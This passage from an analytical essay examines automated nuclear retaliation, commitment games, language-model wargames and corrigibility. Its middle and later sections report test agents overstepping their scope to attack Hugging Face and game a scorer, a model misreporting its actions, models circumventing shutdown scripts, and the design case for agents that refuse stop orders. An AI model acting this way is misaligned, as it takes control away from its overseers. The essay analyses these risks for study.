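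Waiting for detonations is safer still, but it doesn't rule out a false launch. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 released roughly as much energy as a large nuclear warhead. It produced a bright flash, a pressure wave that broke windows across the city, and a detectable ground shock, the three kinds of signal that Perimeter's instruments are said to have monitored. Better instruments could probably distinguish a meteor from a warhead, and Perimeter would also have had to be switched on and out of contact with Moscow to launch. A terrorist bomb or an accident with one of the country's own warheads would be harder to distinguish from an attack, because the nuclear explosion would be real.

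Officers' scepticism helped in 1979, but they were sceptical partly because the situation was calm. A state would switch on a dead-hand system during a crisis, when officers would find the same false warning much easier to believe. So people might not catch every error that a machine would miss.

### An override that nobody used

People may also fail to use an override that works. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to base, killing both men on board. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew could have held fire. According to the British board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their training had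 focused on recognising threats in general and had not prepared them to spot false alarms.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes a study in which pilots said they would not trust an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they told the researchers of confirming evidence that had never existed. Michael Horowitz told Field that the danger is either that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment" or that there is no Petrov at all.

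Machine learning could also make warnings more accurate. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) mentions software that compares an object's speed, shape and altitude with those of a missile, and programs that could recognise a faulty sensor from unusual readings. If these work, they lower the rate of false alarms for both human and automatic systems. A state can use them to improve its warnings without automating the launch.

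### The case for an American dead hand

The main argument for automating nuclear retaliation anyway is that leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made this case in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. Stealthy cruise missiles could also destroy command posts with little or no warning. Lowther and McGiffin fear that a president may soon be unable to detect an attack, choose a response and transmit the order before communications fail.

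They consider three conventional remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, strike first when intelligence shows an attack coming, or station missiles close enough to its rivals to put them under the same pressure. They see drawbacks in all three and propose a fourth option. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks, and an artificial intelligence system would detect an attack, select the matching response and order it. The system would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons, so unlike Perimeter it would not have to wait for an explosion. It would therefore be a launch-on-warning machine, the type most exposed to errors like those of 1979 and 1983.

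O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes that leaders have less time to respond to an attack. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning, though it hides where it will land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach the headquarters of American nuclear forces in Nebraska. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien also argues that the system's data would be least reliable when it mattered most, because an adversary would feed false information to the sensors before a war and attack the satellites and networks once it began. In reply to Lowther and McGiffin's mention of the program that beat everyone at Go, O'Brien notes that a Go player always knows where the pieces are.

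He proposes mundane alternatives: mobile command posts, backup communications, sealed letters for submarine captains, and restoring mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft. Feaver reaches a similar conclusion from the always/never dilemma and favours reforms that give a president more time to deliberate.

Horowitz raised two more objections in his comments to Field. Nobody has fought a nuclear missile war, so engineers would have to train the warning algorithms entirely on simulated data. And a country confident that it can retaliate after an attack can tolerate slower decisions. Lowther and McGiffin reply that relying on a second strike means accepting that a first strike has already happened. It does, but launching within minutes doesn't prevent the first strike either, because the enemy's missiles are already in the air. A faster launch saves some land-based missiles and guards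 against the loss of the leadership. It saves cities only if it makes an attack less likely, and submarines already provide much of that deterrence.

Lowther (2019) replied in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the critics had attacked a straw man, since artificial intelligence was only one of four options. He also complained that they expected perfection from machines while people remain prone to stress, bias and groupthink. Layers of protection have so far prevented a nuclear disaster despite these human failings, and he would require such layers for any AI. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects automation merely because it can fail, but it does not show that the layers would work as well without people in them.

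Five years after the first article, the same two men gave a more detailed design in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the earlier choice. In a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy so. To guard against errors, several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they did not. Both infrared satellites and radars would also have to confirm a launch.

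The agreement rule protects against false alarms only to the extent that the algorithms' errors are independent. If three algorithms each report a false attack 1 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all three do so together once in a million times. If one error in ten has a cause that affects all of them, the figure is about once in a thousand. The training tape of 1979 would have been such a cause, because every algorithm using NORAD's data would have received the same fictitious attack. Separate radars would have given better protection. The rule also weakens the "always" side. If each algorithm detects a real attack 95 percent of the time, all three agree on it only about 86 percent of the time. The remaining cases go to a person, who has even less of the six minutes left.

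The proposal has not become policy. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Other governments may be more tempted. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to tolerate risky automation. They add that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that fewer people could turn them against it. Such states will often have fewer satellites and radars to check a warning.

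### When both sides have a machine

If two opposing machines respond only to nuclear attack, neither will fire first as long as both work properly. But an error in either one could start a nuclear exchange, because a false launch by one machine is a real attack on the other side, and the other machine will retaliate as designed. If each machine has a 0.1 percent chance of a false launch per year, the chance of at least one false launch in 50 years is about 9.5 percent. If a person were in charge on one side, they might recognise the accident and hold back.

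Automated threats over disputed territory can conflict even if no sensor fails. One government might automate a strike against anyone who intervenes in a neighbouring country, while another automates the intervention. This is the game of chicken after both drivers have thrown away their steering wheels. With the payoffs used earlier (10 for winning, −10 for yielding, −1000 for a crash), each driver commits with probability 1 percent in the mixed equilibrium, so both commit in one confrontation out of 10,000.

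That reassuring figure depends on what each driver believes about the other and on how much both care about winning. If each believes that the other commits only 0.9 percent of the time, each does better to commit, and they are certain to crash. If winning is worth 500 and yielding means a loss of 500, perhaps because each government expects to fall if it backs down, then in equilibrium each side commits half the time, and both commit in a quarter of all confrontations.

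Visible commitments should help, because a government that sees its opponent commit first can yield, but both may commit before the news arrives. Suppose each government intends to commit at a random moment in a ten-day crisis unless it has already seen the other do so. If the news takes an hour to arrive, the chance that both commit is about 0.8 percent. If it takes a day, the chance is 19 percent, and if each keeps its commitment secret, both are certain to commit. If both want to be first and so choose a random moment in the opening day, the chance with a one-hour delay rises from 0.8 percent to about 8 percent.

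### Commitments that may fail, and the race to make them

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary bargaining. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford considers two people who can each try to commit to a demand at the same time. Each learns only afterwards, and privately, how much they would lose by backing down. Both may try to commit, hoping that the other will lose little by backing down. If both would lose too much, they reach an impasse, even though a deal would have suited them both and neither reasoned badly.

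Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). In their model, trying to commit carries only a small penalty and succeeds with some probability *q* below 1. After they eliminate every strategy that a rational bargainer would reject, both sides try to commit. A bargainer who expects his opponent to demand nearly everything would get almost nothing by staying flexible, so he may as well make his own demand and hope that the opponent's commitment fails. The negotiation breaks down when both commitments succeed, which happens with probability *q*², or 81 percent of the time when *q* is 90 percent. More reliable commitment devices therefore produce more breakdowns.

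The result carries over only partly to nuclear crises, because a failed sale leaves both parties roughly where they started, whereas a nuclear war is far worse than giving in. With the original chicken payoffs, trying to commit against an opponent who is also trying makes sense only if attempts succeed less than 1 percent of the time. If each side stands to gain or lose 500, the limit rises to 50 percent. At a 40 percent success rate, each government then does better by trying, whatever the other does, and both end up committed in 16 percent of crises. Each has an expected loss of 160, but both would have had zero if neither had tried.

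The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo named this pressure in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He argues that agents who reason about consequences will want to commit as early as possible, and that early commitments can be disastrous because the agents have had little time to think. An agent that expects to yield once it learns of an opponent's commitment has a reason to commit before finding out. Schelling's man who cannot receive a letter is in a similar position, though only by luck. Isolating a weapon protects its commitment in the same way and carries the same danger, because a machine that cannot receive an ultimatum also cannot learn that the other side has already made an irreversible commitment.

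Kokotajlo was thinking of AI systems that might bind themselves almost instantly. Governments are much slower because they have to pay for missiles, sensors and bunkers over many years, which gives their rivals time to notice and object. But once two governments have weapons that can switch from manual to automatic, as in Lowther and McGiffin's design, either can commit in minutes, and the other may have no way to tell.

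## Whether an AI agent would keep a commitment as designed

Schelling's devices, such as the time lock and the roulette wheel, are useful because each does one fixed thing. An AI agent reads its orders and decides what to do about them. A state uses a machine to carry out a threat so that the enemy won't doubt it, but if the machine is an AI agent, the enemy still has to consider what the agent would choose after an attack.

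### A trigger and an agent

A country could automate the same threat of nuclear retaliation with a relay or with an AI agent. The relay launches missiles when sensors detect five nuclear explosions on the country's territory. The agent controls the missiles and has a standing order to retaliate if an enemy attacks with nuclear weapons. The relay will do what its owner announced unless a sensor or a wire fails.

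The agent first has to interpret its order. Terrorists might smuggle in a bomb, or an enemy might fire one warhead by mistake and apologise at once, and the agent would have to decide whether that was an attack because the order doesn't cover either case. A government might want an agent because nobody can list every case in advance, but then neither the government nor its enemy knows how the agent will decide the cases left out.

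An enemy could also try to persuade the agent. The agent has to read messages to recognise a genuine ceasefire, and some of them will be forged. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) cites evidence that language models can defer to signs of authority in what they read, even when these conflict with explicit instructions. It also describes a civilian agent that exceeded its authority after reading ordinary material that nobody had written to mislead it, whereas a retaliation agent would face people trying hard to do so.

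Even an agent that understood the situation correctly might see no point in retaliating. A simple machine avoids Kavka's puzzle because nobody has to decide anything after the attack, but an agent would have to decide. If its training has given it any regard for human life, it has the same reason to hold fire as a scrupulous officer. A government could try to train that regard out of the agent, but the resulting system would have no objection to killing millions of people for nothing, and it might show the same indifference in other situations.

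An unreliable agent can still deter, unless the enemy can make it fail. State B holds back if it puts the chance of retaliation above about 5 percent, so an agent that retaliates 70 percent of the time would deter it. But if engineers built the agent on a commercial model, B can buy the same model and test messages on it until it finds one that nearly always stops it from retaliating. If sending that message cuts the agent's chance of retaliating from 70 percent to 3 percent, the agent no longer deters B. A relay doesn't interpret messages, so B would have to blind the relay's sensors instead.

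An agent that is free to decide can also make the opposite error. A relay does nothing until its sensors respond, whereas an agent may conclude that an attack is coming and strike first, or answer a border skirmish with more force than its owner would have used. The two kinds of error don't cancel out, because the same agent can hold fire after a real attack and open fire in a crisis that its owner would have settled.

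An agent has one advantage over a relay because it can check a warning against other evidence. During the 1979 false alarm, it might have noticed that the radars had detected none of the 1,400 missiles shown on the screens. But it could also doubt a true warning, so the enemy would be no surer of retaliation than if an officer were in charge.

### Language models in simulated crises

Before language models could play out a crisis, strategists were already asking how thinking machines would affect deterrence. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND Corporation study, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) observed that deterrence had largely been a matter of humans trying to understand other humans, and that this would no longer be enough. A commander might have to predict, for example, how an enemy's software would interpret a troop movement. They called for more wargames and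 for research on whether new systems would escalate conflicts.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of invented countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. But the models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not reliably predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models.

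Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a more elaborate game for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a paper with the same title as the 2019 Defence in Depth article. Three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

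On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option on a scale up to 1,000 that was hidden from the models. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning out more violent than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

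Payne counts the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. That figure is probably too high, because he includes every action with a score of 450 or more, a range that covers threats and warnings as well as strikes. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated the lesser actions it had chosen.

| Model | Games in which it scored 450 or more | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats or higher | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Won and lost, no deadline | Won and lost, deadline |
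|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0–4 | 6–2 |

Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some size, but no model chose one in about 650 moves, even when losing badly. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to its starting position, which happened 45 times.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore it, and its highest action in a typical game was nuclear posturing, with a score of 175. With a deadline, its highest action typically scored 900. In one game it built a record of restraint over 18 turns and then, on the last turn, chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited", which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne admits that he can't fully separate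 the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, since only some scenarios had one. Still, a government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have learned little about how it behaves when time is short, as it always would be for an agent that had to respond to incoming missiles.

The models also de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after an opponent's nuclear-level move, and only 18 percent of the time after a move with a score of 450 or more. This fits the worry in the Defence in Depth article that machines would not be intimidated as people are. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. If agents like these ran both sides of a confrontation, a more credible threat might just bring a faster counter-threat.

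Payne's comparison of the models' signals with their actions bears most directly on commitment. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but in the middle range it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. A deterrent threat has to tell the enemy where the line is and what will happen if he crosses it, and an agent that goes well beyond its announcements makes both less clear. But Payne's game allowed bluffing, and nobody had ordered the models to keep their word, so it shows how they acted when free to choose, but not whether they would have obeyed a standing order.

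Better reasoning would not necessarily make an agent safer. Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations of language models acting as agents. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that they found models could engage in catastrophic behaviour and deception on their own, and that stronger reasoning often increased these risks. If that holds for newer models, a government could not solve the problem just by replacing its agent with one that reasons better.

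### The model or the game?

The rules of Payne's game may explain some of the aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and gaining enough territory won the game. A model that took these rules into account would have had good reason never to make a concession, whatever its general disposition.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) raises a similar objection. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected to see the escalation that Rivera and Payne had reported. In League and Dawson's game, AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided it again when Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear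 only when Red had an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame escalation on training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence, while League and Dawson suggest it may come from the objectives in the game. They acknowledge that a few runs of each version cannot settle this. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which could have affected the results. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single model to separate these causes.

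Their explanation would be reassuring about an AI adviser with no goals of its own in a dispute, but less so about a commitment device, because a state gives it an objective and wants that objective pursued. Red's objective resembles what a government might give an agent meant to win a confrontation. Neither Payne nor League and Dawson tested a narrower order to retaliate only after an attack.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single multiple-choice questions instead of a game. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the wording and the country making the decision, and put each of the resulting 9,514 questions to eight models five times. On questions about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, while the share choosing nuclear threats ranged from 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

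These figures look far milder than Payne's, although both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the gap arises because these figures count answers, while Payne's count games. If two players each independently chose nuclear use on 2 percent of their moves, about 55 percent of 20-turn games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap could come from the rules, the deadlines or the pressure of an opponent who is also escalating.

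The models' answers to the benchmark also varied between runs. They matched across all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A relay that gave different outputs for the same input would be considered defective. The test itself caused some of this variation, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options and ran the models at a setting that makes their answers vary. An owner could choose a steadier setting.

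Changing which country was making the decision had a larger effect. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 percent of their answers when North Korea was deciding and 10 percent when the United States was. This difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and the study has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues note that in an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Even if the difference is reasonable, an owner who wants an agent to carry out a fixed policy does not want its decisions to depend on the model's training data about his country.

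These models wrote about imaginary crises and didn't control any weapons. The settings looked like games, and some of the models may have been acting the part they were given. Payne's briefing told one side that its leader was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Models can also repeat history from their training data instead of reasoning. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A military would presumably retrain a model, restrict its tools and write different instructions before deploying it. The percentages from these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often a deployed weapon would misbehave.

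Role-play can still disprove a general assurance. GPT-5.2 is a counterexample to the claim that a model which shows restraint in one crisis will show it in the next. Role-play is much less useful for proving that a model is safe, because good behaviour in a hundred games doesn't show what the model would do if its sensors reported a real attack, and nobody can test that.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

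Incidents during civilian testing in 2026 give better evidence of what agents do with real tools. None involved weapons or a military system.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart made contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how an automated program would score their work. Many had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and were looking for another way to pass.

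The six-day investigation at OpenAI by researchers from METR and Redwood Research has limits. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They also looked only at agents that had joined in the unauthorised communication, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so their figures do not show how often an agent picked at random would join in.

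The agents' motive is more worrying for a retaliation system than malice would have been. A military agent could easily be unable to carry out an order by authorised means, for example because jamming has cut its approved link to the missiles. An agent that strongly favours finishing its task might look for another way. The owner would want that after a real attack, but it could be disastrous after a false alarm.

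OpenAI ran into a similar conflict with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 28 September it shelved the release planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become less likely to stop before a task was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

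A dead-hand system needs an agent that persists through obstacles, since it has to act after an attack has destroyed its commanders and much of its equipment. If training for persistence tends to weaken an agent's respect for limits, a government that selects for persistence may also get an agent that is less likely to respect limits. The relationship isn't fixed, though. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one, was better than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. If the company is right about its own product, this behaviour improved in one version and got worse in the next. A military could not assume that an agent that passed its tests would still pass them after an update.

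Evidence that agents resist shutdown is thinner, and includes a 2024 claim that language models could copy themselves to avoid it.

A misaligned system pursues something other than what its owners intended. The Hugging Face agents fit that description because OpenAI wanted them to complete security tasks and they worked on deceiving the scorer instead. The inconsistent answers in the benchmark are better described as unreliability, while Payne's results could reflect misalignment, unreliability or a sensible response to his rules. Together, these findings make it reasonable for a government to plan for the possibility that its agent is misaligned, but they provide no estimate of how likely that is for a military system.

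Even a small probability that an agent would fail to keep its commitment as designed would matter. Showing by experience alone that a fixed machine is reliable enough would take centuries without a false launch, and for an agent the count would start again whenever its engineers retrained it.

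## Why the design removes the means of stopping a misaligned system

When engineers find that an AI agent is pursuing the wrong goal, they normally switch it off and retrain it. A state that has made its agent unresponsive may be unable to do either. Better engineering cannot easily fix this, because an enemy who knows the owner can stop the agent can try to force the owner to do so.

### The argument step by step

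The problem follows from five claims:

1. An automated threat is credible only if the enemy believes that no pressure will halt the system.
2. An enemy who cannot put pressure on the system can put pressure on its owner.
3. The system must therefore refuse to stop when its owner orders it to under pressure.
4. The system cannot reliably tell a coerced order from a sincere one.
5. It must therefore refuse sincere orders too, including an order that the owner gives because the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

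Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, presents deterrence as the rationalist case for an automatic launch device, but warns that once someone activates the device, its "preprogrammed and unalterable goals" determine whether it escalates. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives states a reason to delegate more to AI agents. It also cites work showing that the power to commit, used carefully, generally benefits whoever has it. But that benefit depends on the agent carrying out the commitment its owner meant to make.

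The first claim is too strong. State B holds back if it thinks retaliation is more than about 5 percent likely, so a system that ignored only one stop order in ten could still deter it. The owner of a misaligned agent would then fail to stop it one time in ten. To deter State B, the system would also have to keep refusing once it had ignored an order. Otherwise the owner could eventually stop it by repeating the order, and an enemy could force him to do so.

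The enemy might pressure state A's leaders to switch the system off by threatening to destroy another city, or it might capture a minister who has the codes. It may not need to apply any pressure, because the leaders would want to stop their own machine after an attack. A machine built to make the threat believable has to refuse their order even though it is sincere.

Cryptography can show that an order came from the president but not why he gave it, so it does not refute the fourth claim. A captured minister would enter the same code as a free one. A president who gives in to save a city does want the system to stop, but his order is coerced because he would not have given it without the enemy's threat. To detect this coercion, the system would have to work out what he would otherwise have done, using evidence that the enemy can manipulate.

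Shops that use time locks accept a similar disadvantage on a small scale. The Los Angeles Police Department advises them to put up a sign reading "Clerk Cannot Open the Time Lock Safe", and the clerk can't open it even when nobody is threatening them. *Holdup Delay Locks* describes locks that make anyone who dials the combination wait, usually for 15 minutes. It warns that these locks can increase the risk of theft if employees are inattentive, because anyone can open the safe during the two or three minutes after the wait. Still, an honest clerk loses only about 15 minutes, and the money stays in the safe during the wait, whereas an AI agent that nobody can stop goes on acting.

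### Four cases

A system is sound if it pursues what its owner intended. Combining this with the two kinds of stop order gives four cases.

| Stop order | System | If the system obeys | If the system ignores the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | Sound | The enemy removes the deterrent and can attack | The deterrent survives and the coercion fails |
| Coerced | Misaligned | The enemy removes the deterrent, and a dangerous agent with it | The coercion fails, but the agent goes on pursuing the wrong goal |
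| Sincere | Sound | The owner can end a crisis or keep a ceasefire | The owner cannot stand down |
| Sincere | Misaligned | The owner contains the fault | An armed agent goes on pursuing the wrong goal, and its owner cannot call it off |

Ignoring a shutdown order clearly helps the owner only when the order is coerced and the system is sound. It is disastrous when the owner has discovered a real fault. If the order is coerced and the system is misaligned, obeying it would help the owner, even though he doesn't know that the system needs to be shut down.

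The argument for ignoring orders depends on how often an enemy would coerce orders to a sound system, compared with how often the government would need to correct a misaligned one. A government that trusts its engineers and fears its enemy will expect coercion to be more common, so it will want the system to ignore orders. If it is wrong about the engineering, it will find out only after it has given up the means to correct the system.

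### Which lever each property disables

When the system is an agent, persuasion is another way to influence it, which means giving it information or reasons that change its assessment, without threatening it or offering it rewards.

| Lever | What disables it | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Isolation, or irrevocability after the trigger | The ability to call the system back |
| Shutdown | Tamper resistance, or irrevocability after the trigger | The simplest way to halt it |
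| Reprogramming | Tamper resistance, and isolation if updates arrive remotely | The only direct way to correct its goal |
| Threats | Isolation or indifference | Probably little |
| Offers | Isolation or indifference | Probably little |
| Persuasion | Isolation, or indifference that extends to information | The ability to explain a mistake |
| Force | Tamper resistance and continuity | The last resort |

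Continuity prevents commanders from stopping a system by ceasing to send it orders, though it doesn't block the orders they do send. An ordinary army unit that hears nothing from its commanders and receives no supplies will eventually stop fighting, but engineers build a dead-hand system to carry on in that situation.

Reprogramming is the most important means of controlling a misaligned agent, because the other means may halt it but leave its goal unchanged. Designers also have the most reason to prevent reprogramming, because an enemy who can install new software can turn the weapon against its owner, which is worse than switching it off.

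Persuasion is hard to separate from threats. "If you launch, our submarines will destroy your remaining cities" is a threat, but it is also information about what will happen. This message can sway an agent that weighs the consequences of retaliating. To prevent that, designers have to make the agent disregard those consequences, and then its owner can't stop it by pointing them out either, even if they are real.

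Concrete, armour and spare parts protect the system against everyone, including its owner, whereas a lock can let the owner in and keep an enemy out. Suppose a state runs copies of its agent at 20 sites, any one of which can carry out the threat. An enemy with a 90 percent chance of destroying each site, independently of the others, has only a 12 percent chance of destroying all 20. The state knows where the sites are and might have a 99 percent chance at each, but it would still have an 18 percent chance of leaving at least one running.

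A dead-hand system has to work after the people who hold its keys are dead, so the agent may need to hold keys itself. If it can replace those keys, it could lock out its owner. Norway told its officers in 1949 to treat any order to stop as false, and engineers could train an agent to do the same. That agent would reject a genuine order to stop as a forgery, even without a lock.

### Corrigibility

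AI researchers worry that agents might resist correction even if nobody has designed them to. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, explain why this could happen by default. An agent will usually achieve more of its current goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal, so it has a reason to prevent its programmers from turning it off or changing what it wants. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

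- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as an off switch, or at least to report that they are broken.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

The designers of an unstoppable deterrent set out to build a system that resists being turned off. Soares and colleagues think that failing to make a highly autonomous agent corrigible, so that it doesn't resist correction or shutdown, would be reason enough to abandon a project.

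"Corrigibility" uses a simple model of an agent with a shutdown button to study the problem. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have to decide how much to reward the agent for shutting down when they press the button. If the agent expects a reward of 10 from its normal work and 5 from shutting down, it gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If the reward for shutting down is 15 instead, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

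Builders can adjust the reward so that the agent is indifferent to the shutdown button, but an indifferent agent will make no effort to keep the button working. If the agent commands drones and writes new control software for them, it may leave out the stop command because including the command takes slightly longer.

Indifference also makes the agent plan as if nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. The agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must then have landed heads, so the agent's expected value under the formula rises from 5 to 10. The agent will therefore build the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

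Soares and colleagues did not find a solution, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described corrigibility as an open problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a newer proposal to train agents to have no preference between running for a longer or shorter time. In simple grid games, such agents collect nearly as many coins as they can in the time they have, but choose more or less at random whether to extend the game. Thorstad objects that they give up whatever they could have gained by staying on. That loss would be especially serious for a dead-hand system, which is meant to stay on while an enemy tries to destroy it.

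Thorstad also doubts that agents are as likely to resist shutdown as these arguments suggest. An agent may care about what people want as well as about its main task, in which case it won't automatically put self-preservation first. A request to stop is also evidence that something has gone wrong, so an agent that had meant to continue may decide to stop. Experimental results are mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of 13 models got around a shutdown script to go on solving maths problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 percent or less for two of them, but only to 72 percent for the third, Grok 4. Continuing to solve the problems could not have caused any significant harm.

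These are good reasons not to assume that every agent will resist being shut down. They are less reassuring about a deterrent agent, because its builders have trained it not to treat a request to stop as evidence of a mistake.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has an incentive to keep its off switch working. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. Suppose it assigns a 60 percent chance to the action being worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and waits, the human will allow it only if it is good for her,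 so waiting is worth 6 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The result depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If lightning hit the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to act. Similarly, they say that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

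*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a robot with a faulty model of what people value may ignore a shutdown command and cause large losses. It concludes that robots of this type are no substitute for a working shutdown button.

The human in the original game also knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a human knows whether her computer's operating system is old or modern, and her AI assistant knows which of the two some code will run on. Modern code crashes the old system, while old code merely fails to run on the modern one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair earns 1 on average.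 If it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the pair earns 1.75. The pair therefore does best when the assistant sometimes bypasses the human, even though she is perfectly rational.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer to her. An agent in a bunker with working sensors could easily conclude that it knows more than leaders whose sensors are lost. But the leaders may know that the agent is faulty when the agent itself does not.

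An agent that shared the current goals of A's leaders would also make a poor deterrent, because B could predict that it would let them switch it off after an attack. To make the threat believable, the agent has to act on what A's leaders wanted before the attack, even if they want something different afterward.

### An illustration with a coercer

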